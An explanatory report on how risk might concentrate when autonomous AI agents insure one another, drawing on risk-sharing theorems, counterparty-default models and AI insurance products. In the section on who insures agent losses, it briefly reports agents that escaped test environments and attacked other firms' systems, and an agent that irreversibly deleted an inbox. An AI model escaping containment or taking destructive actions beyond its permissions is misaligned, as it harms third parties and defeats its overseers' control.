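# Risk concentration when autonomous AI agents trade and insure each other

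## How AI agents could trade and insure risk

An AI agent is an AI system that acts with little human direction. The agents discussed here can make contracts and payments. Agents already buy data and computing services over the internet, and in principle they could also trade risk. One agent would pay another to bear a possible loss, and the second might pay a third to bear part of it. Insurers, banks and clearing houses have long traded risk this way, with people deciding whom to trust and at what price. If agents made those decisions, they could trade large amounts of risk quickly, without a person reading each contract.

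### A chain of three contracts

Suppose an AI agent runs a warehouse for a furniture retailer. The retailer is the agent's principal, the firm it acts for and whose money is at stake. Each week there is a 5% chance that a big delivery arrives late, in which case the retailer owes its customers $10,000. (The figures in this example are made up.) Late deliveries cost the retailer $500 a week on average, but it would rather not risk losing $10,000 in a single week. So its agent pays $600 a week to a second agent, which promises to pay $10,000 whenever the delivery is late. This is insurance, in which one party takes a regular fee, called the premium, and covers another's loss if a named event happens.

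The second agent gains $100 a week on average, but occasionally has a week in which it loses $9,400. Whether that is a good deal depends on its risk tolerance, which means how much risk it accepts for a given reward. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average outcome and not its spread, would sell the cover for anything above $500, while a cautious one might want $700. A warehouse agent that looks for the lowest price will therefore tend to end up with the insurer that has the highest risk tolerance.

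Having many customers also helps the insurer. Suppose it covers 20 warehouses on the same terms and holds $50,000 of its own funds. These funds are its capital, which absorbs losses before its creditors lose anything. Together with $12,000 in weekly premiums, the capital is enough to pay six claims. If delays at different warehouses are independent, seven or more claims will arrive in the same week about once in 30,000 weeks.

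If the insurer still wants less risk, it can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. For example, it can give half of its premiums to a third agent, which agrees to pay half of every claim. If the reinsurer makes the same deal with most of the other insurers in the market, it becomes a hub, an agent that holds contracts with an unusually large share of the other agents.

Then a storm closes the port that all 20 warehouses rely on. Their reliance on the port is a common exposure, a risk that many agents share, so they lose together even without contracts between them. The insurer owes $200,000. If the reinsurer pays its half, the insurer has $156,000, and each warehouse gets 78% of what it is owed. If the reinsurer has collapsed and pays nothing, each gets 28%. The extra loss is contagion, the spread of default from one agent to others through what they owe each other. More capital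 at the reinsurer would have prevented the contagion but not the losses from the port closure.

Under limited liability, owners can lose no more than they put in, so the insurer's owners lose their $50,000 and the warehouses bear the rest of the loss. A careful warehouse agent could have asked for collateral, meaning assets that the insurer hands over or locks up to secure its promise. But full collateral on 20 contracts would tie up $200,000, four times the insurer's capital, and the cover would become much more expensive or unavailable.

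A bank that has lent money to the insurer could protect itself by buying a credit default swap. The seller of the swap collects a regular fee and pays the buyer if a named borrower or bond defaults. The buyer need not have lent anything, so the swaps on one insurer can add up to more than it ever borrowed. Like every other promise in the chain, the swap is worth only what the counterparty, the other side of the contract, can pay.

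### What agents can pay, sign and trade

AI agents can already control money on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single firm runs, because whoever holds the private key that signs transactions controls the assets. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) distinguishes systems that only read the ledger, systems that draft a transaction for someone else to approve, and systems that sign on their own. Nobody can reverse a payment once it is final, so a mistaken signature is much worse than a mistaken web search.

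An agent can control a wallet without owning the money in it or being liable for a debt. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers*, major merchants have begun to state in their terms that a purchase by an authorised agent counts as the customer's own. Under such terms, an agent's promises are backed by its principal's money.

The busiest payment system built for agents is x402. An agent asks a server for data, the server replies with a price, and the agent signs a transfer of a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer keeps it worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator then submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used data collected in August 2026 to count 11.64 million such payments in 30 days on Base, the blockchain they studied. The payments totaled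 about $639,000, an average of roughly five cents each. The researchers also found 386,665 agent identities in a public registry.

These counts are a poor measure of how much agents really trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced all 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44.1 million, and checked whether the money reached anybody outside the payer's own cluster of linked wallets. The money provably went in a circle in 21% of payments and stayed inside one cluster in another 64%. Some of this may be legitimate bookkeeping by firms that hold wallets for their customers, but it isn't trade between independent parties. Only $187,861, about $670 a day, demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. Independent trade could be as high as $20.3 million, because they could not identify most recipients.

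Ling and colleagues also found that payments were extremely concentrated, forming star shapes around a few operators. Most of those stars are one operator moving its own money around, and an x402 payment leaves no outstanding promise that could later fail, so this concentration is not early evidence of the kind of hub at issue here.

Ordinary card networks have made more progress with well-known companies but disclose less about volume. Mastercard's Agent Pay is a deployed product. The company told investors in October 2025 that agents had completed purchases on its network and that US Bank and Citibank cardholders could use the service (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). By March 2026 it had also demonstrated live agent payments with banks across Latin America and the Caribbean (Mastercard, 2026). Visa is running a pilot in which banks test agent payments in controlled settings, with live cards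 and real merchants.

Simple algorithms have traded in financial markets for decades, but agents that read the news, form a plan and place the order themselves are newer. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, puts autonomous trading somewhere between prototype and early deployment, and expects most agents in the near term to work as supervised assistants or execute orders within tight limits. This is one economist's judgment rather than a count of trading desks.

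Fireblocks' *x402 agent*, a developer guide from a company that safeguards digital assets, recommends a list of approved payees, a cap of about one dollar per payment, hourly or daily spending limits, and manual approval by a human. Fireblocks applies these rules on its own servers, not in the agent's code, so they still hold if somebody hijacks the agent. Under such rules, an agent can make small purchases, such as data, on its own but needs human approval to pay a $10,000 claim.

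*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Safeguards may also weaken as the volume of transactions grows. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that the insurance broker Lockton warned in November 2026 that human checks on autonomous transactions are becoming less effective.

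### Who insures the losses that agents cause

Existing insurers carry most of the insured risk from AI agents, often without having meant to. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk sat in "silent" cover, meaning policies for cyber attacks, professional mistakes or general liability that were never priced with agents in mind. If an agent leaks a customer's records, the firm will claim on one of these policies and argue about the wording afterwards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells dedicated cover and gains if firms believe their existing policies leave a gap, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

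Insurers are now rewriting their policies to address AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews public documents on 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen explicitly cover AI losses, six are older lines that may or may not pay for them, and six exclude AI in some form. Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI models since 2018, and newer sellers such as Armilla and AIUC cover liability when a model or an agent causes harm. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, issued wording that lets them exclude generative AI from January 2026. The paper's classifications are based on what insurers say in public, and an actual contract may pay less.

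AIUC offers explicit insurance for AI agents. The company publishes a safety standard, audits agents against it and prices the insurance based on how safe the agent is. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a sales agent that accidentally exposes personal data. A vendor whose agent passes the audit could get better terms, much as a driver does for having airbags.

Pricing is hard because agents leave poor evidence. Li, an actuarial consultant, describes a case in which the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. The deletion was immediate and irreversible, and it was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Some incidents are also of a kind nobody anticipated when drafting policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction.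 According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording, and it is unclear whether an autonomous agent fits the definition of an attacker.

The most important gap for the warehouse example is cover for an event like the storm, which causes many losses at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses correlated across many insurers' clients, such as those from a fault in one widely used AI model. Insurers will sell even tens of millions of dollars of cover for one firm's bad agent, but they cannot pay claims out of premiums when a fault hits thousands of policyholders on the same day.

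### Do agents insure each other yet?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known live market in which AI agents insure other AI agents, but parts of one exist. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Next Insurance, which belongs to Munich Re, has a chatbot that can sell customers a binding commercial policy without a human agent. An insurance company is still liable for claims on the policy.

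Pact Network comes closer by offering refunds to agents whose paid requests fail. The agent pays a small premium with each request, most of which goes into a pool of stablecoins. If the server times out or returns an error, the pool automatically refunds the price of the request and the premium, with no claim form or person involved. The developers have put one version on a test network, and they describe another with pools that hold real stablecoins. The customers are agents, but the insurer is a set of fixed rules with a flat premium, no risk preference and no process for seeking reinsurance.

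The remaining schemes are only proposals. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes insuring each monitored task separately, with its own premium, limit and deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears first). *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard, under which an underwriter would back an agent that handles a customer's money. Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, a separate project from Pact Network, notes that existing specifications let agents identify themselves, delegate work and move money, but none makes one party financially liable to another for a result that is never delivered. Sharma's draft would write that liability into a signed contract and pass it down a chain of subcontractors. Agents that adopted something like it would have most of what the three contracts in the warehouse example need.

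Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that the designer of an AI agent can in principle choose its preferences, whereas a principal who hires a human negotiator has to accept that person's preferences largely as they are. A firm could therefore choose how much risk its agent tolerates. Hadfield and Koh add that developers can't be sure what their agents are really optimising, so an agent's risk tolerance may differ from what the firm asked for.

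### The question and three answers

If AI agents could sell risk to one another, it might flow to the least risk-averse agents, and those agents might become hubs whose failure harms everyone they insure. No experiment has tested this whole hypothesis. Evidence on parts of it comes from theorems about risk-sharing, the history of insurance, simulations of default, and measurements of how AI models choose between gambles.

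One view is that trade moves risk to whoever can best bear it, so a large, risk-tolerant central agent makes the others safer. A second is that risk collects in agents that cannot pay claims, because an insurer with little to lose can always offer the lowest premium. A third is that similarity between agents matters more than any central agent, because agents that share a model can make the same mistake at the same time even if they have no contracts with each other.

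## The view that risk goes to those best able to bear it

In the 1960s, economists studying deals between insurance companies worked out how a group should divide its losses. The largest share should go to whoever has the highest risk tolerance, which is the main reason to welcome a market where one bold AI agent insures many cautious ones. This result is a theorem, so it holds for any people, companies or software that meet its assumptions.

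### How a group should divide its losses

*Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) analysed insurers that trade parts of their risks with each other. Suppose each agent has a utility function, which gives a score to every level of wealth, and prefers the gamble with the higher average score. For a risk-averse agent, each extra dollar adds less to the score than the last, so losing a dollar lowers the score more when the agent has already lost a lot.

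A division of losses is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. One can be found by giving each agent a positive weight and choosing the division that maximises the weighted sum of average scores. At the maximum, an extra dollar of loss must lower the weighted sum by the same amount whichever agent pays it, because otherwise moving a dollar of loss from one agent to another would raise the sum. This condition must hold in every possible outcome. Two outcomes with the same total loss give the same equations and therefore the same division.

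So each agent's payment depends only on the total loss, not on whose warehouse flooded. In effect, the agents pool all their losses and then split the total. Ghossoub, Ren and Wang (2026), in *Counter-monotonic Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Distortion Risk Measures*, call this a cornerstone of the theory and note that no agent's payment falls when the total loss rises. The economist Robert Wilson extended the idea in 1968. According to the short history in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025), he mainly wanted to know when a group that shares risk efficiently can make decisions as if it were one person with one utility function.

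The shares are simplest if each agent has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that its attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich it is. The utility of wealth w is then −exp(−w/t), where t is the agent's risk tolerance in dollars. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, interprets t as roughly the amount at which the agent would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that wins t or loses half of t.

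With this utility function, every dollar an agent has already lost multiplies the damage from the next one by exp(1/t). To keep the weighted damage equal across agents as the total loss grows, an agent with twice the tolerance must take twice as many of the extra dollars. If T is the sum of all the tolerances, an agent with tolerance t therefore pays:

(t ÷ T) × total loss + a fixed amount

The fixed amounts are premiums, and they add up to zero. Cautious agents usually pay them and tolerant agents usually receive them. In the two-party case, *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (2014) calls the resulting share a "well known ratio". As one agent's tolerance grows without limit, its share approaches 100%, so a risk-neutral agent takes the whole loss and everyone else pays only a premium.

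### Five agents and one pool

Smith also gives the standard approximation for the most an agent would pay, on top of the average loss, to get rid of a risk. It is the variance of the loss (its average squared distance from the mean) divided by twice the agent's tolerance. In the warehouse example, an insurer that charges $600 to cover an average loss of $500 is just compensated for the risk if its tolerance is about $24,000.

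Suppose five agents each hold one independent risk with a variance of 500, with amounts in thousands of dollars. Four of the agents have a tolerance of 10 and the fifth has a tolerance of 160, so the tolerances add up to 200. Under the sharing rule, each cautious agent takes 5% of the pool and the tolerant agent takes 80%.

| Cost of risk (thousands of dollars) | Each agent keeps its own risk | Five equal shares | Shares in proportion to tolerance |
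|---|---|---|---|
| Each cautious agent | 25 | 5 | 0.31 |
| The tolerant agent | 1.56 | 0.31 | 5 |
| All five together | 101.56 | 20.31 | 6.25 |

The pool has a variance of 2,500. The tolerant agent bears 0.8² of that, or 1,600, and dividing by twice its tolerance gives a cost of 5. The group's total cost is 6.25, which is what the whole pool would cost a single agent with a tolerance of 200, so this group behaves like one person in Wilson's sense. Most of the saving comes from pooling, since equal shares alone would cut the cost from about 102 to about 20. Moving most of the pool to the tolerant agent saves another 14.

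One agent holding 80% of the pool may not be dangerous if its risk tolerance reflects its wealth. Smith reports that the decision analyst Ronald Howard interviewed top executives and typically found tolerances of about one-sixth of a firm's equity, meaning what the firm owns minus what it owes. By that rule, a firm with a tolerance of $160,000 has $960,000 of equity, while the standard deviation of its share of the pool is only $40,000. Smith also argued that large companies should usually accept more risk than such rules suggest, because each of their many shareholders bears only a small part of any loss.

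But Howard's figure comes from firms run by people. A developer could give an AI agent a risk tolerance of $160,000 without giving it any money, as Hadfield and Koh's point about chosen preferences implies.

The efficient shares also stay the same if the risks are related. Bühlmann and Jewell emphasise in *Optimal Risk Exchanges* that the form of an efficient deal depends on the parties' utility functions, not on the probabilities. If all five risks always struck together, as when a storm closes a port, the tolerant agent would still take 80%. The total cost would be 31.25, which is five times the cost with independent risks but less than a third of the cost without sharing.

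### Why cheap bargaining could help

The theorem does not determine the premiums. In the example, sharing saves the group about $95,000, and any way of dividing that saving is efficient. *A fixed point approach for computing actuarially fair Pareto optimal risk-sharing rules* (2023) states more generally that every set of positive weights gives an efficient rule, so there are infinitely many. Bühlmann and Jewell proposed choosing among them by requiring that no company profit at the others' expense in the long run. But if the tolerant agent in the example received premiums that only covered its average payouts, its cost of risk would rise from $1,560 to $5,000 without compensation, and it would do better to stay out. The other agents have to pay it at least $3,440 above the average loss, so they all need to bargain over the premiums.

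Borch similarly found that if every participant in a real market accepts the going price, the market will not in general reach an efficient division of risk, and the participants have to negotiate. His earlier article, *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties*, compared reinsurance to a bargain counter rather than a supermarket. Shoppers who use the same fixed-price supermarket have no reason to swap purchases afterwards, but bargain hunters often do. Insurers that had done all they could in the market might therefore still gain by swapping risks directly.

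Negotiations between many companies are slow and expensive, but AI agents could help. Hadfield and Koh expect agents that do market research and check prices to cut the costs of trading substantially. They think this pushes markets toward the ideal economy that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu described in 1954, in which competitive trade leads to an efficient outcome. Hadfield and Koh are writing about agents that shop for consumers, but their argument could also apply to agents that look for a risk-tolerant insurer.

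It is less clear how well agents bargain. Hadfield and Koh cite one set of experiments in which language models bargained much as theory predicts and another that found large disparities in the deals that different agents got. Poor bargaining may not matter much for how risk is allocated. A poor negotiator in the five-agent example would pay too high a premium, but the risk would still go to the tolerant agent as long as the two reached a deal.

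Advocates of agent-run risk markets expect them to give agents an alternative to selling, as well as lower costs. CoinMarketCap's unsigned article *Risk Is the Missing Layer in the AI Agent Economy* describes how automated tools managing pooled funds reacted when hackers exploited a crypto token in 2026. The tools sold their holdings in milliseconds because they could not buy partial cover or find another agent to take on the risk. If selling is every agent's only option, they all sell at once and nobody is left to buy. The article proposes a market in which a user would describe the protection they want, and an agent would get quotes from three underwriters and arrange a custom contract. At present, less than $125 million of the roughly $79 billion in decentralised finance (lending and trading run by programs on a blockchain) has any risk cover.

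The writer wants these contracts to be fully collateralised, so that nobody has to trust the seller. That would deal with the problem of unpaid claims, but it would tie up much more capital, as in the warehouse example, because an insurer could no longer back many independent risks with the same funds.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurance made maritime trade and commercial nuclear power possible by pricing risk and limiting losses, and that it could do the same for AI agents. Fang, a proponent of the Agentic Risk Standard, told Lichtenberg (2026) that the paper behind the standard was a first step and that detailed models of risk in different uses should come later.

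### A simulation in which AI-run firms buy insurance

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms that could adopt AI and insure against losses from its failures. A language model, Qwen3-8B, decided for each firm whether to adopt AI and whether to buy cover, and it also handled the negotiations. The researchers based the losses on an AI agent's actual attempts at office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and converted the results into dollar amounts. Each run covered 300 simulated days, and they ran every version three times.

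When a language model ran the firms and insurance was on sale, 82% of firms had cover at the end and an average of 1.33 went bankrupt, compared with 4.33 when insurance was not on sale. When fixed rules replaced the language model and insurance stayed on sale, only 41% had cover at the end and 4.67 went bankrupt. The rule-based firms suffered about 79 serious losses without insurance, compared with seven for the firms run by the language model.

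The averages of 1.33 and 4.67 come from only four and 14 bankruptcies over three runs. The 41% also depends on a cutoff that the researchers chose for when a rule-based firm buys insurance. The benefit of insurance looks more reliable, because Yuan and colleagues varied prices, losses and other settings in 14 further comparisons, and insurance reduced bankruptcies in 13 of them and made no difference in the other.

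An insurer in the simulation pays claims only from capital above a floor of 22% to 30% of its starting capital, and the customer bears any shortfall. So an insurer can leave a claim unpaid, but it can't bring down another insurer. As a group, the insurers were never under much pressure. Four private insurers and a backstop fund started with a combined $26.5 million and collected $7.8 million in premiums, against $4.7 million in claims.

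Yuan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out reinsurance, failures that spread between insurers, and a fault at one AI vendor that hits many firms at once. Insurers also pay valid claims immediately, before the simulation checks whether a firm is bankrupt. The results are decent evidence that firms run by a language model will buy cover and benefit from it when the insurers are sound. They can't show where risk ends up when agents trade it, because the firms only buy insurance, and the researchers chose the sellers and the pricing formula in advance.

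### The official case for credit derivatives

Shortly before the financial crisis, officials made a similar argument about the market for credit derivatives, the family of contracts that includes credit default swaps. Greenspan (2005), in *Risk Transfer and Financial Stability*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, noted that the face value of these contracts had grown sixfold in three years to $4.5 trillion. He said they had made the banking system more stable by helping the largest banks reduce their exposure to individual borrowers.

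Greenspan also addressed the worry that banks were just moving the risk elsewhere. Much of it was going to institutional investors such as pension funds, which borrowed far less than banks and could wait longer for their money. He thought such investors might naturally have "a greater tolerance for risk than banks", which is Borch and Wilson's argument. He also expected buyers of protection to police the sellers, and believed they generally did this better than regulators.

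The International Monetary Fund took the same position a year later, in a chapter on credit derivatives in its *Global Financial Stability Report, April 2006*. The chapter opened with what the IMF saw as a growing recognition that spreading credit risk more widely had "helped to make the banking and overall financial system more resilient", as Salon reported in *Brother, can you spare some credit?* (2006). The IMF's directors agreed, according to its *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006).

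Under the theorem, however, a group should share losses in proportion to tolerance, so risk spreads out only if tolerance is already spread out. Sixteen agents with a tolerance of $10,000 each could replace the one with $160,000 in the example. The pool's cost of risk would be just as low, and no agent would hold more than 5% of the risk, so the low cost does not require a hub. Officials had little data on whether the credit market looked like sixteen small agents or one large one.

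Greenspan said that no available data showed how much risk had left the banks or who now held it. Face values were a poor guide, because a dollar of the riskiest slice of a loan portfolio could carry 30 or 40 times as much risk as a dollar of the safest. He relied on a 2004 study by an international group of supervisors, who interviewed market participants and found no evidence of "hidden concentrations". The Fund's directors called the lack of information about where risks went a major challenge, and warned that the market had not yet been through a severe downturn.

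Two years later AIG, an insurer that had sold a lot of this protection, needed a government rescue. Greenspan and the Fund had good reasons to think that risk could move to investors better able to bear it, but much weaker reasons to think that it had actually moved to them.

### What the theorem assumes

The sharing rule requires every agent to be risk-averse or risk-neutral. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (2024) proves that among risk-seeking agents, the efficient arrangement is close to a lottery, with the whole of a gain going to a single winner. Ghossoub and colleagues describe the equivalent for losses, a "scapegoat" allocation in which one agent bears the whole loss. They don't analyse groups that mix risk-averse and risk-seeking agents, and a market of AI agents from different developers might well be such a group.

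The simple version of the theorem also assumes that the agents agree on the odds. Wilson considered members with different beliefs, and *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) later corrected his main result for that case. In practice, when agents insure each other, an optimistic insurer is hard to tell from a risk-tolerant one. If an insurer thinks the furniture delivery is late 3% of the time when the true figure is 5%, it will expect to profit from a $400 premium and offer the cheapest quote, so the risk will go to the agent with the worst forecast.

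The theorem also treats the losses as fixed, but a retailer with complete cover has less reason to pick a reliable carrier. Smith mentions work by Shavell and Holmström showing that, for similar reasons, it can be best to leave some risk with a cautious manager even if shareholders could bear it more easily.

The view also assumes that an agent's risk tolerance matches that of the people whose money is at stake. Suppose the fifth agent in the example acts as if its tolerance were $160,000, but its principal's true tolerance is $10,000, the same as everyone else's. The agent still takes 80% of the pool, and the group's real cost of risk is $81,250, compared with $25,000 if the five agents had taken equal shares.

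Above all, the theorem assumes that every agent pays what it owes, however large the total loss. Greenspan acknowledged that transferring risk through derivatives works only if those who take it on can meet their obligations. Hadfield and Koh point out that if AI agents are liable in their own name, the law would have to ensure that they own assets a court could seize. In the model of repeated bargaining in *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing*, a buyer may also limit how much cover it takes from a relatively poor partner so that it can still buy insurance in the future.

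The simple sharing rule has no such caution, because under constant absolute risk aversion an agent's wealth does not affect its share. The agent with a risk tolerance of $160,000 gets 80% of the pool whether it owns $1 million or $1,000.

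## The view that risk collects in agents that cannot pay

On the second view, the agent that ends up with most of the risk is likely to be one that cannot pay when its clients need the money. The Borch–Wilson sharing rule does not prevent this, because it does not depend on what an agent owns. The evidence is theorems and economic models, most of them about banks or about traders in general.

### Adding default to the five-agent pool

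In the five-agent example, the tolerant agent's 80% share of the pooled losses has a standard deviation of $40,000. Suppose its premiums exactly cover its average losses and it also has $60,000 of capital. It can pay in full unless its losses exceed their average by more than $60,000, which is 1.5 standard deviations. If losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that happens in 6.7% of periods.

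Those are also the periods when its clients most need payment. The hub defaults only when the pool's total loss is more than $75,000 above average, and the average excess is then about $97,000. The hub owes 80% of that, roughly $77,500, so it uses up its capital and leaves $17,500 unpaid. If the four cautious agents split the shortfall equally, each pays about $4,400 on top of the $4,850 excess on its own 5% share. They are still better off than without a pool, where each would face about $19,400 of excess losses alone. But an agent that counted on full payment may have kept too little capital to cover its part of the shortfall.

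The chance of default depends heavily on the hub's capital:

| Capital of the tolerant agent | Chance of default | Average unpaid claims per period |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 49% | $15,500 |
| $20,000 | 31% | $7,900 |
| $60,000 | 6.7% | $1,170 |
| $120,000 | 0.1% | $15 |

With the $960,000 of equity that Howard's rule implies, the hub would default only if its losses were 24 standard deviations above average. It is fragile here only because it has the risk tolerance of a much richer firm.

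The figures also assume that the five risks are independent. If they always occurred together, the standard deviation of the hub's share would be about $89,000, and an agent with $60,000 of capital would default 25% of the time.

### Why an agent with little to lose can charge less

The last column of the table also measures what the hub's owner gains from limited liability, because the clients absorb those claims. This gain is larger when the owner has put in less capital, so the agent with the least capital can quote the lowest price. A risk-neutral owner who put in $60,000 could cut the hub's total premium by $1,170 and still break even on average, while one who put in only $20,000 could cut it by $7,900. Both could go slightly lower, because a smaller premium leaves less money for claims and so increases the clients' losses.

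This happens even if the owner dislikes risk. Someone who put $1,000 into an agent loses the same $1,000 whether the agent falls short by $2,000 or by $200,000, so they have little reason to care which it is. The agent's quotes will look like those of an agent with very high risk tolerance, and a warehouse agent that compares only premiums can't distinguish the two.

Acharya and Bisin (2014), in *Counterparty risk externality*, describe a seller's temptation to "collect premiums today and default tomorrow". A seller is deterred by what it would lose by defaulting, such as its customers and the future value of its business. A well-known insurer has a lot to lose. A developer who can close one agent and launch a copy under another name may have much less to lose, unless buyers can trace both agents to the same owner.

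Sellers are also more tempted to promise too much when they insure against risks that hit everyone at once, such as the storm that closes the port, than when they insure against unrelated late deliveries. In Acharya and Bisin's model, a seller that could default at no cost would want to do so whenever the price of cover is higher than the average payout. Buyers pay such a markup mainly for shared risks, because pooling cannot remove them.

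### Promises that other buyers cannot see

Suppose the four cautious agents know that the hub has $60,000 and accept a 6.7% chance that it defaults. After they sign, the hub takes 80% of a second pool of the same size. The losses in the two pools are independent, and the new premiums again cover only the average losses. The hub's chance of default rises to 14%. Average unpaid claims in the first pool rise from $1,170 to about $2,100 per period, so the first group's contracts are worth less even though their terms have not changed.

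Acharya and Bisin call this a counterparty risk externality. An externality is a cost that a deal imposes on people outside it. Here, each new customer makes the seller's existing promises less reliable, and neither the new customer nor the seller has to compensate the earlier customers.

They illustrate it with an economy that has two possible futures. In the good one, which has a 90% probability, the buyers have money and the sellers have nothing. In the bad one, only the sellers have anything, 10 units in total. Each contract promises one unit in the bad future, so the sellers can honour ten contracts. If they default, they lose everything they have and suffer a fixed penalty for every contract they sold.

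Buyers cannot see how many contracts a seller has issued, so the price does not depend on that number. When the cost of default is 0.01 units per contract, the sellers issue about 548 contracts and 98% of the promised money goes unpaid. When the cost is 0.5 units, they issue about 11 contracts and 9% goes unpaid. The second result is doubtful. At the price Acharya and Bisin give, about 0.30 units, a seller could issue ten contracts, honour them all and get a utility of about 3.0 by the paper's own formula, compared with 1.35 from defaulting. The first result doesn't have this problem, because the price there is so low that selling contracts and honouring them earns almost nothing.

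The buyers in this model correctly predict how much of each contract will go unpaid and pay correspondingly little for it, less than 0.01 units in the 548-contract case. In the bad future, they receive everything the sellers have, however many contracts exist. The sellers bear the default costs, which they could have avoided by selling less. But no seller acting alone has a reason to sell less, because the price it gets for one more contract is the same whether it has sold ten or 500.

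A market of AI agents could be worse for buyers than in the model. If a warehouse agent underestimates how many other policies its insurer has sold, it will overpay for its own policy and learn of its mistake when the insurer defaults.

Some economists doubt that the externality justifies much intervention. Pirrong (2009), in *Nirvana Is Just a Band*, was sceptical of an earlier version of the argument, which Acharya and four co-authors had made during the debate over whether to require exchange trading and central clearing of derivatives. Acharya and Bisin's later formal model shows that hidden trades can cause overselling, but it does not show how common this is in real markets.

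### Agents that ignore rare losses

A developer has to give an AI agent some instruction about risk, and an obvious one is to keep the chance of losing more than its capital below 1%. Banks and insurers use the same idea, called Value-at-Risk. A firm's 1% Value-at-Risk is the loss that it exceeds only 1% of the time. It does not measure how large the losses are beyond that point.

*Quantile-based Risk Sharing* (Embrechts, Liu and Wang, 2017) shows how a group should divide a loss if each agent wants the lowest possible Value-at-Risk. The efficient solution is to split the worst outcomes into sets and assign each set to a single agent.

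Suppose all five agents in the pool use the 1% measure, and premiums cover the average loss. In the worst 1% of outcomes, the first agent pays the whole excess over the average. The second agent pays it in the next-worst 1%, and the third and fourth agents take the next two slices. The fifth agent covers the remaining 96% of outcomes. Each of the first four agents has a 1% chance of paying anything, so its Value-at-Risk is zero and it holds no capital. The fifth needs about $82,000. If the agents had shared every loss in proportion, they would have needed $116,000 in total, so the slicing cuts the capital they need by 29% without removing any risk.

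The first agent is almost always idle, measures its own risk as zero, and has set nothing aside. In the worst 1% of outcomes, it owes $133,000 on average and bears the largest losses in the group. The fifth agent is the only one with capital, but someone looking for a dangerous hub would probably pick it because it pays claims in almost every period.

Agents that ignore very rare events can also drop a moderately rare one from their calculations by splitting it among themselves. If a storm has a 4% chance of closing the port, five agents can use a random draw to decide which of them takes the full loss. Each agent then faces a 0.8% chance of that loss and ignores it as too rare. Embrechts and colleagues proved that the market price of cover then falls to zero, because no agent sees a reason to pay for it.

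Adding agents makes this worse. If a hundred agents each ignore events with a probability below 0.1%, the chance that at least one ignored event happens can approach 10%. A firm could do the same by splitting itself into subsidiaries, and Embrechts and colleagues warn that regulators who rely on Value-at-Risk have to limit such splitting. Extra copies of an AI agent would presumably be cheaper to set up than subsidiaries.

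The arrangement is also very sensitive to errors in the estimated odds. If the probability of a loss in the first agent's slice is 1.1% rather than 1%, that agent's Value-at-Risk jumps from zero to about $116,000. Embrechts and colleagues proved that if even one agent uses Value-at-Risk, no efficient division stays close to efficient when the forecast is slightly wrong.

According to *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024), making the agents more careful about uncertain probabilities only moves the point beyond which the group ignores the size of a loss. Such agents also wouldn't settle on proportional sharing, since *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) proves that a division in which everyone's losses rise together is never efficient for them.

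Expected shortfall does help, because it is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, so the first agent would have to count the $133,000. If all the agents use it, they can divide losses efficiently so that nobody's payment falls when the total rises, as cautious agents do in Borch's theory. The developer's choice between two similar-sounding instructions could therefore determine whether the agents share the worst losses or one agent bears them.

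### Agents that would rather gamble than share

A risk-seeking agent prefers a gamble to a certain outcome with the same average. Suppose three such agents must cover a loss of $90,000. They could pay $30,000 each, or they could roll a die to choose one agent that pays everything. With the die roll, each agent has a one-third chance of losing $90,000, so its average loss is still $30,000. If an agent's utility from losing x thousand dollars is −√x, its expected utility is about −5.5 from sharing and about −3.2 from the die roll, so all three prefer to roll the die.

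The die roll produces a scapegoat allocation, in which one agent bears the whole loss. This can cause a default even when the group has enough capital to cover the loss. If each of the three agents has $40,000 of capital, they have $120,000 in total and could pay equal shares of the $90,000 loss. After the die roll, the loser pays $40,000 and the other $50,000 goes unpaid.

Lauzier, Lin, Wakker and Wang prove in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* that their lottery result for gains also holds for losses, so every efficient division of losses among strictly risk-seeking agents is a lottery of this kind. They assume that the agents can use a random device, such as a die, and that outcomes have an upper limit, such as losing nothing. Without such a limit, two risk-seeking agents could keep betting against each other at ever higher stakes.

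The 2026 version of the paper also covers groups that mix cautious and risk-seeking agents. The risk-seeking agents still choose a scapegoat for whatever part of the loss they take on, while the cautious agents share their part in the usual way. Even a few risk-seeking agents in a mostly cautious market could therefore concentrate some of the losses.

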